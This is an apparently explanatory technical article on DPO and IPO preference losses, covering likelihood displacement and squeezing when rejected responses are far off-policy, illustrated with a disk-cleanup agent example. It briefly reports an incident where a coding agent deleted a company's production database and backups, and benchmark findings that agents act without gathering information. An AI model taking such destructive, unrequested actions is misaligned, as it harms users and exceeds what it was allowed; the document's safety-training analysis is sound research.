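# Preference losses that limit the damage from rejected responses a model would never produce

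## What is a preference loss, and when is a rejected response far off-policy?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, a chosen response that a human or AI rater preferred, and a rejected response. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to earn a high reward. DPO remains in use. For example, *Limite 1B*, a November 2026 technical report on a language model, describes a variant of it.

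A preference loss is the quantity that preference training minimizes. When developers use DPO to teach safe behavior, some of the rejected responses in the data are disastrous ones that the model would practically never produce. At the start of training, DPO's loss pushes down the probability of these responses with the same weight as any other rejected response. This can also lower the probability of the chosen response (likelihood displacement) and concentrate probability on the outputs that were already most likely (squeezing). Several alternative losses aim to prevent this.

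### An agent with a full disk

The model under training is the policy. A frozen copy from before preference training, the reference model, serves for comparison. Both write text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. That product is minute for a response of any length, so it is easier to work with its natural logarithm, a sum over tokens in units of nats:

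$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Every nat lost divides the probability by about 2.7.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) applied DPO to models on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user whose disk is almost full wants help deleting files to free as much space as possible. The request is legitimate, so the agent shouldn't refuse, but it has to infer that important files should stay.

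Suppose a developer writes a training pair for a request like this one (the figures are illustrative). In the chosen response, the agent lists the large log files and asks before deleting any. This response is 40 tokens long and has a log-probability of −40 nats under the reference model. In the rejected response, which is 60 tokens long and has a log-probability of −300 nats, the agent wipes the production database.

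The agent could also delete the logs without asking, a third response that isn't in the pair. The model sometimes does this, and it is unsafe because the user may need the logs. Such a habit is plausible given Plaut's results, in which all 19 open-weight models typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information first. Deleting the database is a realistic worry too. In Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Jer Crane, founder of the small software company PocketOS, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups on April 24, 2026, with a single call to the cloud provider.

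A developer could train only on the chosen response, but *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) argues that such imitation teaches an agent what to do at a dangerous step but not what to avoid, because the unsafe alternative never enters the data. The paper tested agents on simulated household tasks with hazards such as a stove left burning. The untrained agent completed 3% of tasks safely, and an agent trained by imitation completed 22%. An agent trained on pairs that differ only in the one decisive action did modestly better, at 28%. DPO on entire safe and unsafe trajectories scored zero, so in these tests the comparison helped only when it isolated the unsafe choice. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gives related evidence from reinforcement learning with an AI judge. Agents refused 87% of harmful tasks when the judge compared trajectories in pairs, and 79% when it scored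 each trajectory separately.

### The loss and its gradient

DPO's derivation begins with the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The policy should maximize an expected reward $r(x,y)$, minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far its output distribution has moved. The policy that solves this problem exactly is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

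where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues insert this into the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which a rater prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r^+-r^-)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, it cancels. Only the policy and the reference model remain, and the separate reward model becomes unnecessary. In its place stands the implicit reward, which is β times the change in a response's log-probability since the reference model.

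The margin Δ is the change in the chosen log-probability minus the change in the rejected one, and the loss for a pair depends on nothing else:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)=\log\!\left(1+e^{-\beta\Delta}\right)$$

Plaut describes β = 0.1 as the usual default. At that value, if training raises the chosen response in the disk example from −40 to −35 nats and lowers the rejected one from −300 to −315, the margin is 5 + 15 = 20 nats and the loss is 0.127. If the chosen response instead falls to −50 and the rejected one to −330, the margin and loss are the same. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that DPO requires the chosen response to gain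 only relative to the rejected one, so its absolute probability can drop.

Differentiating the loss with respect to the model's parameters θ gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta\Delta$$

The reference model is frozen, so training can change Δ only by changing the policy's chosen log-probability minus its rejected one. Gradient descent therefore pushes the chosen log-probability up and the rejected one down, with the same weight βσ(−βΔ) on both. The weight shrinks as the margin Δ grows but never reaches zero at any finite margin. With β = 0.1, it is 0.050 at a margin of zero, 0.027 at 10 nats, 0.012 at 20 and 0.0007 at 50.

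*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places DPO in a family of losses of the form $f(\beta\Delta)$, where $f$ is convex and slopes downward at zero, so that training begins by widening the margin. DPO uses the logistic curve above. IPO (identity preference optimization) uses a squared distance, and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), without its supervised term, uses a hinge, which goes flat beyond a certain margin. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compares the same three losses in the same form. A loss with an extra term for only the chosen response falls outside the family because it depends on more than Δ.

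### How far is far?

Preference data is on-policy when the responses come from the policy being trained. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also includes responses from a recent checkpoint of that policy. Data from elsewhere, such as a public dataset, another model or a human writer, is off-policy. A response's origin is an imperfect guide to how likely the policy is to produce it, since another model may write exactly what the policy would have written.

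*P$^2$-DPO* (2026) instead counts a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small constant ε. This test is hard to apply to whole responses because their probability shrinks as they get longer. The chosen response in the disk example has a probability of e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so in practice nobody would see the model produce exactly those 40 tokens either, even if it often says something similar. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes most of this problem. The chosen response then averages −1 nat per token, a geometric mean token probability of 0.37, and the rejected one averages −5 nats, or 0.0067.

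*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures closeness to the policy with this same geometric mean. It also finds that the mean varies considerably among a model's own samples, because models are more confident on some prompts than on others. An open-ended question can be answered in many reasonable wordings, and each of them gets a low score. *WPO* corrects for this by dividing each token's probability by the expected probability of a token sampled at that position. The uncorrected mean is therefore best compared with the means for the policy's own answers to the same prompt.

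An average can also hide a few very unlikely tokens. A response with 50 tokens at −1 nat and 10 tokens at −25 also totals −300, and in a tool call those ten might spell out the destructive command. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) tries to detect when a rejected response has become very unlikely, using the geometric mean of the token probabilities in one version of the method and the lowest tenth of them in another. The database response, at 0.0067, is far below the default threshold of 0.10 for the geometric mean.

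There is no agreed cutoff for when a rejected response is far off-policy. For practical purposes, it is far off-policy if it is so improbable that neither it nor a close paraphrase would appear in any realistic number of samples from the model.

### The first training step

Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model. At that moment every log-probability has changed by exactly zero:

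$$\Delta=\big[-40-(-40)\big]-\big[-300-(-300)\big]=0$$

The loss is therefore log 2, about 0.693, and the gradient weight is β/2, or 0.05 with β = 0.1. Both numbers would be the same if −300 were −60 or −3,000. The policy already gives the chosen response a log-probability 260 nats higher than the rejected one, but so does the reference model, and the loss subtracts one gap from the other. Lowering the loss to 0.127 requires widening the policy's gap by 20 nats, to 280, the same increase that a pair with no initial gap would need. Later in training, the weights differ between pairs, but each depends only on how much the pair's gap has changed since the start.

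Zhou and colleagues imagine on-policy sampling that draws both responses from the current policy and keeps only the pairs that already have a label in the dataset. Each pair would appear with probability proportional to the product of its two responses' probabilities, which is e⁻³⁴⁰ for the disk example, so that pair would almost certainly never contribute to an update. In ordinary DPO, it contributes on every pass over the dataset, with the same initial weight as a pair the model might have written itself.

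Other losses in the $f(\beta\Delta)$ family share this property. Their starting weight is $-\beta f'(0)$, which depends on the loss but is the same for every pair. Averaging over length doesn't remove the property either. *Limite 1B* replaces the summed log-ratio with its mean per token and sets β to 5, on the grounds that a summed margin grows with the number of tokens and so partly reflects length. In the disk example, the starting weight would then be 2.5/40 ≈ 0.063 on the chosen log-probability and 2.5/60 ≈ 0.042 on the rejected one, so it would depend on each response's length but still not on how improbable the response is.

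The size of the update depends on both the weight and the gradients it multiplies, which differ between responses. But the weight does not shrink just because the model already gives a response almost no probability.

### Where such pairs come from

The original recipe for DPO, from Rafailov and colleagues, is to sample both responses from the reference model and then have people label them, so the rejected response is unlikely to be far off-policy. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also observes that rejected responses sampled from the policy tend to lie where the model is confident. But Rafailov and colleagues note that practitioners would like to reuse public datasets. When a dataset's source model is unavailable, they suggest fine-tuning on the chosen responses first, which narrows the mismatch between the model and the dataset but does not train the model directly on the rejected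 responses.

On-policy safety data is also hard to collect because the worst acts are rare. If an agent wiped a database once in a million attempts at a task, a developer would need about a million attempts to collect one on-policy example. Lee and colleagues build their pairs from the agent's own unsafe behavior, by rewinding the simulated environment to the step that caused the violation and eliciting a safer action there. This works for mistakes the agent actually makes, so it would supply plenty of examples of logs deleted without asking but probably none of a wiped database.

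Developers therefore write disastrous responses themselves or have other models write them. *JANUS* (2026) describes a group of cooperating models that invent a user request and a set of tools, then simulate a high-risk trajectory without running any real tool. In *RePolicy* (2026), a project on safeguards for agents, a language model wrote complete safe and unsafe trajectories, including the tool calls and the environment's replies. In *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), developers built 18,654 pairs for DPO by injecting errors into good responses, such as leaving out a safety check or fabricating a tool's output. Rejected responses made this way may stay fairly close to the policy, because most of the surrounding text can remain ordinary. A disaster written by hand can be far off-policy even when the act itself is only rare, because the developer chose all the wording.

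General preference data is also often off-policy. The UltraFeedback dataset that Zhou and colleagues used has 63,000 pairs from models other than the one they trained. Training on off-policy pairs can still work. Plaut built pairs from the trajectories of 27 models and deliberately left out Mistral NeMo 12B, one of the four models to be trained. DPO on safety pairs made the four models much safer on average, and NeMo's results were similar to the others'.

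When a rejected response's origin doesn't show how far off-policy it is, a developer can measure this before training begins by dividing the reference model's log-probability for the response by its length. DPO needs that log-probability anyway to compute the loss.

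## Why can pushing down a response the model never gives change what it does give?

Pushing down a response that the model almost never gives can change what it does give, even though that response has almost no probability to lose. The probabilities of all responses depend on the same parameters, so training moves many of them at once, and DPO's loss leaves most of the output distribution unconstrained.

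### What the loss permits

Fisch and colleagues work out which policies minimize the DPO loss in a simple case where no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for every response, so it can set each probability freely. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so every global minimum has an infinite margin on every pair, whatever the value of β. The chosen response can contribute only a finite part of that margin, because its probability can't exceed one. In the disk example, its log probability can rise by at most 40 nats. The rest of the margin has to come from lowering the rejected response's probability to zero.

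Beyond that, the loss constrains the policy very little. A policy is optimal if and only if the total probability of the rejected responses goes to zero while every chosen response keeps a nonzero probability. In the disk example, a policy that never wipes the database is optimal if it gives the chosen response a probability of 99%, but it is also optimal if it gives that response one chance in a billion and otherwise deletes the logs without asking, a response that appears nowhere in the data.

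β doesn't prevent this, even though in DPO's derivation it sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A typical dataset has only one label for each pair, so in the data raters prefer the chosen response 100% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that implies an infinite difference in reward, which outweighs any finite penalty. Fisch and colleagues conclude that β can slow the approach to a degenerate policy but can't stop it. They think the simple case is fairly realistic, because language models have far more parameters than a preference dataset has pairs.

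Conflicting labels would make the best margin finite, but they wouldn't determine where the remaining probability goes. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that you can take any policy that minimizes the DPO loss, multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the dataset by the same factor, and give the remaining probability to any other responses. The new policy still minimizes the loss because the factor cancels out of every margin.

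These results describe where training could end up. Which of the permitted policies a real model approaches depends on the gradient.

### One token position at a time

At each position, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_j$ into probabilities $p_j=e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The log-probability of a token $k$ responds to the logits as follows:

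$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_j}=\mathbb{1}\{j=k\}-p_j$$

Suppose the chosen and rejected responses first differ at a position where the chosen one has token $c$ and the rejected one has token $r$. DPO pushes $\log p_c$ up and $\log p_r$ down with equal weight. The gradients of both terms with respect to the logit of token $j$ contain $-p_j$, which cancels and leaves $\mathbb{1}\{j=c\}-\mathbb{1}\{j=r\}$. The logit of $c$ rises, the logit of $r$ falls by the same amount, and no other logit moves. If training could adjust each logit independently, the chosen token could not lose probability here.

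After this position the two responses have different contexts (a context is the prompt plus the tokens so far), so the model has a different distribution for each and nothing cancels. In the chosen response's contexts, the upward push acts alone, which is what a developer wants. In the rejected response's contexts, the downward push acts alone. A step of size $s$ that lowers $\log p_r$ changes the logits by

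$$\Delta z_j = s\,p_j\ \ (j\neq r),\qquad \Delta z_r=-s\,(1-p_r)$$

When the loss pushes down a rejected token, every other token's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same proportionality for negative updates in reinforcement learning. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) shows that, for softmax policies, the push on the rejected token's own logit gets stronger as the token becomes less likely, up to a fixed ceiling.

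Suppose the rejected response opens with a sentence of its own, and the agent then has to pick an action, which we treat as a single token. At that point, the agent would delete the logs without asking with probability 0.70, ask first with probability 0.29 and wipe the database with probability 0.01. The first column of the table shows the effect of a single push against wiping the database, with $s=1$, which is much larger than a real training step. The other two columns show the effect of the same push on different starting distributions.

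| Action | Deleting without asking is likeliest | Asking is likeliest | Wiping is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete logs without asking | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.29 → 0.22 | 0.42 → 0.60 |
| Ask first | 0.29 → 0.22 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.18 → 0.20 |
| Wipe the database | 0.01 → 0.002 | 0.01 → 0.002 | 0.40 → 0.20 |

In the first column, the probability of wiping the database falls by only 0.008, since it started at only 0.01. The probability of asking first falls by about 0.075, even though the update didn't target it. Deleting without asking gains both amounts. The same shift happens in the second column, but the result is better because the most likely action there is the safe one. The push raises the probability of whichever action was already most likely in that context.

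The third column is different because the rejected action is common. Pushing it down frees a lot of probability, and both alternatives gain. A first-order formula for softmax changes, which *F-GRPO* (2026) sets out, gives the dividing line. For a token $i$ other than the rejected one,

$$\Delta p_i\approx s\,p_i\Big(p_i+p_r-\sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

The sum of squares is the average probability the model gives to a token it samples. When the rejected token is very improbable, $p_r$ contributes nothing, and another token gains only if its own probability is above that average. A large $p_r$ lowers this threshold, so even fairly unlikely alternatives can gain.

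Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this concentration of probability the squeezing effect.

### How the effect reaches ordinary contexts

So far, the damage is confined to contexts that the model hardly ever reaches, since they begin with text from a response it would never write. If the logits in each context were independent, squeezing there would barely matter. But a language model computes its logits everywhere with the same parameters. In the last layer, the logit of token $j$ is the inner product of a vector for the token, $w_j$ (its unembedding), and a vector for the context, $h$ (its hidden embedding). If a training step changes only the token vectors, a change in the logits at context $u$ carries over to another context $o$ like this:

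$$\Delta z_j(o)=\frac{\langle h_o,h_u\rangle}{\lVert h_u\rVert^2}\,\Delta z_j(u)$$

In practice, the inner product between the hidden embeddings of different responses is nearly always positive. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that more than 99% of these inner products were positive in Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback data. So if deleting files without asking is the most likely continuation of the rejected response's opening, pushing down a response that wipes the database will also tend to raise the logit for deleting without asking in contexts where the agent does real work.

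Real training changes the other layers too. Ren and Sutherland account for this with the empirical neural tangent kernel, a more general measure of how strongly an update in one context moves the logits in another. They assume that these relative influences stay fairly stable during training.

### Squeezing in trained models

Ren and Sutherland prove part of the effect for a softmax classifier with fixed input features. One downward push on a class always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely other class. The effect on the remaining classes depends on the shape of the distribution. They gain as much as the most likely one if the distribution is flat, but all lose probability if one class already has nearly all of it.

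In an example with 50 classes, a few were much likelier than the others. Pushing down the likeliest class shifted probability to the other likely classes and hardly changed the unlikely ones. The same push on a class with a probability of about 10⁻⁵ sharply raised the top class and lowered everything else, including three classes that had been fairly likely. The trend was stronger with 1,000 classes, and language models usually have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens.

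They then ran DPO on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from either UltraFeedback or Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and various unrelated texts. All of these log-probabilities eventually fell. Those of the chosen responses fell more slowly than those of their paraphrases, which DPO did not directly push up. The paraphrases matter because a developer wants the model to ask before deleting, however it words the question.

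To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland looked at the model's most likely token at each position along the chosen response. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 nats in eight epochs. By comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses raised their log-probability from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that such concentration may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training. Mouiche and Bahi report a similar pattern in Pythia-410M, with regions where probability was already low losing a disproportionate amount of it.

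To test whether the low starting probability of the rejected responses was the cause, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on the chosen and rejected responses together before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable. The probabilities of other responses then fell more slowly during DPO, and the most likely tokens ended up with less probability than in the standard procedure. Before DPO, AI judges slightly preferred the standard model, as expected. After four epochs of DPO, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the new model in 69% of comparisons and Claude 3 Haiku in 60%.

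This is good evidence that the starting probability matters, although training on the rejected responses may have changed other things. Training on them first is an unattractive remedy for the disk example, because the developer would have to teach the agent to wipe databases. The rejected responses in these datasets were also ordinary chat answers, much less extreme than a handwritten catastrophic response.

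DPO does reduce the weight on each pair as its margin grows, but Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* that it does so too late. They studied models that handle both images and text, and they locate the problem where σ(βΔ) is between about 0.8 and 0.99. At β = 0.1, that corresponds to margins of roughly 14 to 46 nats, over which the weight drops from 0.02 to 0.001. At 14 nats, the pair still has 40% of its starting weight.

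Zhang and colleagues describe an easy rejected response as one whose loss is already negligible. That fits a response that DPO has pushed down, but a response that was already improbable under the reference model still starts at full weight.

### Why the chosen response can fall even at a shared position

Razin and colleagues, who named likelihood displacement, call it benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

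Razin and colleagues' simplest experiments use one-token responses, so the model predicts the chosen and rejected responses from the same context. Each prompt contains a statement, and the model says whether it agrees. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one random prompt at a time and averaged the results over ten prompts. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03.

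Most of that probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes", so the displacement was benign. But when the two tokens had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability. In OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" raised the probability of "No" and "Never".

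Pushing down a response the model never gives can change what it does give because training also moves the hidden embedding $h$, which every logit depends on. This could not happen if the logits were independent. The direction that best separates the chosen token from the rejected one is $w_c-w_r$, the difference between their vectors. Moving $h$ in that direction changes the logit of every token $j$ by an amount proportional to $\langle w_j,\,w_c-w_r\rangle$.

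Suppose, for illustration, that token vectors have two coordinates, one for how negative a word is and one for how casual it is. Let "No" be (1, 0.5), "Never" (1.5, −0.5) and "Yes" (−1, 0.5). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.5, 1), which points towards less negative and more casual words. A unit step in that direction lowers the logit of "Never" by 1.25, leaves "No" unchanged and raises "Yes" by 1. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains on both. In a real model, changes to the token vectors also directly raise the logit of "No", and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token does worse the more its vector resembles the rejected token's, and the more the vectors of other likely tokens align with the difference between the two.

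For longer responses, the similarity of the hidden embeddings matters as well. Razin and colleagues reduce it to a single number, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle \sum_{k} h^+_k,\ \sum_{k'} h^-_{k'}\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert \sum_{k} h^+_k\Big\rVert^2$$

Here $h^+_k$ and $h^-_{k'}$ are the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen and rejected responses. The first term reflects how strongly pushing down the rejected response also pushes down the chosen one. The second reflects how much pushing up each token of the chosen response also pushes up the others. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. In the full theorem, each inner product has a coefficient that depends on the model's token probabilities. The score sets all these coefficients to one because Razin and colleagues found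 that most of them are positive.

They tested the score by sorting preference data by CHES and running DPO on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, in all three models they tried, the probability of the chosen responses always fell more in subsets with higher scores, and it rose in subsets with low scores. Two simpler measures of similarity, the edit distance between the texts and the inner product of their final hidden embeddings, didn't predict the fall.

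The score also depends on length, since a longer rejected response adds more inner products to the first part of the score. In the disk example, the first part has 40 × 60 = 2,400 inner products and the second has 40 × 40 = 1,600, so the score is positive whenever the average inner product between the two responses is more than two-thirds of the average within the chosen one. A long handwritten rejected response that describes a catastrophic action, paired with a short safe answer, can therefore get a high score even if the texts aren't especially alike.

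Fisch and colleagues reach a related conclusion from a much cruder model, in which a response's probability depends only on how often each word occurs in it. If "list the logs" is the chosen response and "wipe the logs" is the rejected one, the shared words cancel, so training raises the probability of "list" and lowers that of "wipe". The chosen response gains at first, but as the probability of "list" keeps rising, "list list list" takes nearly all the probability because every word in it benefits. In this model, the chosen response degrades faster when the pair is more similar. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several other papers also attribute this degradation to similar pairs, though they measure similarity differently.

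### Improbable and dissimilar are different properties

A response is improbable if the model would hardly ever write it, and dissimilar to the chosen response if the model represents the two texts differently. A rejected response can easily be one without the other. If a developer copies the agent's usual disk report and changes only one command, to one that wipes the database, the result is very improbable but probably still similar to a chosen response in the same format. A rambling script in another programming language would be improbable and probably dissimilar.

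Both accounts predict trouble for the copied report, but their predictions differ for the script. Ren and Sutherland accept that the upward push cancels the effect of the downward one when the contexts are identical, but they expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts differ, so on their account the script should do a lot of damage. The CHES score has no term for how improbable the rejected response is. If the script's embeddings are different enough to give a low score, the score predicts that the chosen response's probability will hold steady or rise.

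Both could be right, since CHES predicts only what happens to the chosen response. The exact text in the dataset might become more likely while squeezing makes other good responses, which nobody is measuring, less likely.

The experiments don't show whether a rejected response's low probability contributes to displacement. Displacement doesn't require off-policy data, because Razin and colleagues produced a harmful case with responses sampled from the model itself, where most pairs were two refusals. Off-policy data doesn't always cause displacement either. When they trained on human-labeled responses from various other models, the chosen responses became more likely, but they did not report how improbable the rejected responses in that dataset were. A direct test would hold the CHES score fixed and vary only the probability of the rejected response.

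Other pairs in the dataset make the effect even harder to predict. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely and unrelated responses barely changed, as intended. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many of the chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses in different pairs. For example, if a general-purpose dataset rejects an answer for asking a needless question, that pair could weaken the model's habit of asking before deleting files. In the analysis by Razin and colleagues, one pair can also make the chosen response of another less likely, even when the two have distinct preferences.

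### When a falling chosen response is harmless

Some fall in the chosen response is to be expected, according to *From r to Q* (2024). The argument starts from an identity. If one samples responses from the reference model and averages their implicit rewards, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

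A Kullback–Leibler divergence is positive whenever two distributions differ, so any change to the policy makes the reference model's own responses less likely on average. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. If that works, the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference model, so they must also become less likely on average. In a summarization experiment with Pythia 2.8B, the chosen responses became less likely when DPO followed this fine-tuning, but their implicit rewards stayed above zero without it.

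This explains why a fall in likelihood need not be a malfunction, but not every fall is safe. The identity concerns an average over the reference model's samples and doesn't determine where the probability goes. *From r to Q* warns that DPO after such fine-tuning lowers the likelihood of all the data in favor of extrapolated responses. Razin and colleagues found similar displacement without fine-tuning in the one-token experiments, so fine-tuning isn't required for it to occur.

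When the chosen response loses probability, where that probability goes matters more than how much is lost. In the disk example, a drop in the chosen response's log-probability from −40 to −50 nats doesn't by itself change the agent's behavior, since the agent was never going to produce that exact text. The total probability of all the responses in which the agent asks first matters more, and the chosen log-probability is only a rough indicator of it. The drop is harmless if the lost probability moves to other ways of asking, but the agent becomes less safe if it moves to deleting without asking.

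Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where many different answers are acceptable and DPO has a good record. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* points to mathematics and reasoning as the opposite case, where few responses are correct and several papers report that DPO tends to make performance worse. A tool call on a live system may be closer to mathematics, since most alternatives to a safe command don't do the same thing safely.

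A developer can't count on chosen responses to regain probability they lose early in training. In the experiments in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch of DPO kept losing it in each of the next three epochs.

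## What does IPO's fixed target margin limit, and what does it leave free?

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between the chosen and rejected responses widens, so it sets no limit on the margin. Identity preference optimization (IPO) gives every pair the same finite target margin and penalizes deviation in either direction. This limits how far training drives the probabilities of the two responses apart, but both probabilities can still fall together without limit, and responses outside the data remain unconstrained.

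### Where the target comes from

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derive IPO from a general objective that they call ΨPO. It compares the policy's response $y$ with a response $y'$ from μ, the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. Leaving out the prompt, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\tau\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

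Here $p(y\succ y')$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, Ψ is any function that never decreases, and τ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, as β does in DPO. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]\Big)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, setting Ψ to the logit, $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, gives the same optimal policy as DPO. The logit has no upper bound. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.6% adds about as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 73%. A unanimous preference adds an infinite amount, so no value of τ can then keep the losing response's probability above zero, as in the analysis by Fisch and colleagues.

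Labels can also easily be unanimous by chance. If 80% of raters would prefer one response, three labels will all favor it about half the time. Azar and colleagues think that conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback suffers less from this problem because developers regularize the separate reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

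IPO uses the identity, $\Psi(q)=q$, which can't exceed 1. The optimal margin between two responses is then

$$\Delta^*(y,y')=\frac{p(y\succ\mu)-p(y'\succ\mu)}{\tau}$$

where $p(y\succ\mu)$ is the average probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from μ. This margin can never exceed 1/τ.

A developer doesn't know these averages, only which response won each comparison. Azar and colleagues prove that it is enough to fit the margin to 1/τ when the first response of a pair won and to 0 when it lost. Every labeled pair counts once in each order, which gives

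$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(\Delta-\tfrac1\tau\big)^2+\Delta^2\Big]=\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

The last term is a constant, so the loss for a pair is the squared distance to a target margin of 1/(2τ):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

To see the difference from DPO, suppose that many raters label one pair and that no other pair constrains it. With β = τ = 0.1, the two losses have these optimal margins:

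| Raters who prefer the chosen response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.9 nats | 3.0 nats |
| 99% | 46.0 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 nats |

Azar and colleagues use bandit problems, in which a policy picks one of a few actions and generates no text, to illustrate the contrast. With two actions, a uniform reference model and a unanimous preference, DPO's policy converges to always picking the preferred action for any τ. IPO's policy picks it with probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 99.3% for τ = 0.1, 62% for τ = 1 and 51% for τ = 10.

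They also trained policies over three actions for 18,000 steps. In one dataset, action a beat b and c, and b beat c, with one label for each pair. DPO always converged to choosing a, while IPO kept probability spread across the actions when τ was large. At τ = 1, the formula for the optimal policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

In another example, one action never wins a comparison, like a disastrous response that appears in a dataset only as the rejected one. Azar and colleagues report that DPO sends this action's probability to zero for every τ, while IPO lowers it by an amount that depends on τ. But the dataset printed in the paper for this example compares only the other two actions, so neither loss would move the third. The plotted runs presumably included a comparison that the third action lost.

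These examples support the claim that τ controls IPO's solution when the policy has a separate parameter for every action. Azar and colleagues left language models to future work.

### What zero loss permits

With τ = 0.1, the target margin is 5 nats. The table shows some possible outcomes for the disk example, where the chosen response (asking before deleting logs) starts at −40 nats and the rejected one (wiping the production database) at −300.

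| Outcome | Chosen | Rejected | Δ | IPO loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −40 | −300 | 0 | 25 | 0.693 |
| Only the chosen response gains | −35 | −300 | 5 | 0 | 0.474 |
| Both fall | −60 | −325 | 5 | 0 | 0.474 |
| Only the rejected response falls | −40 | −320 | 20 | 225 | 0.127 |

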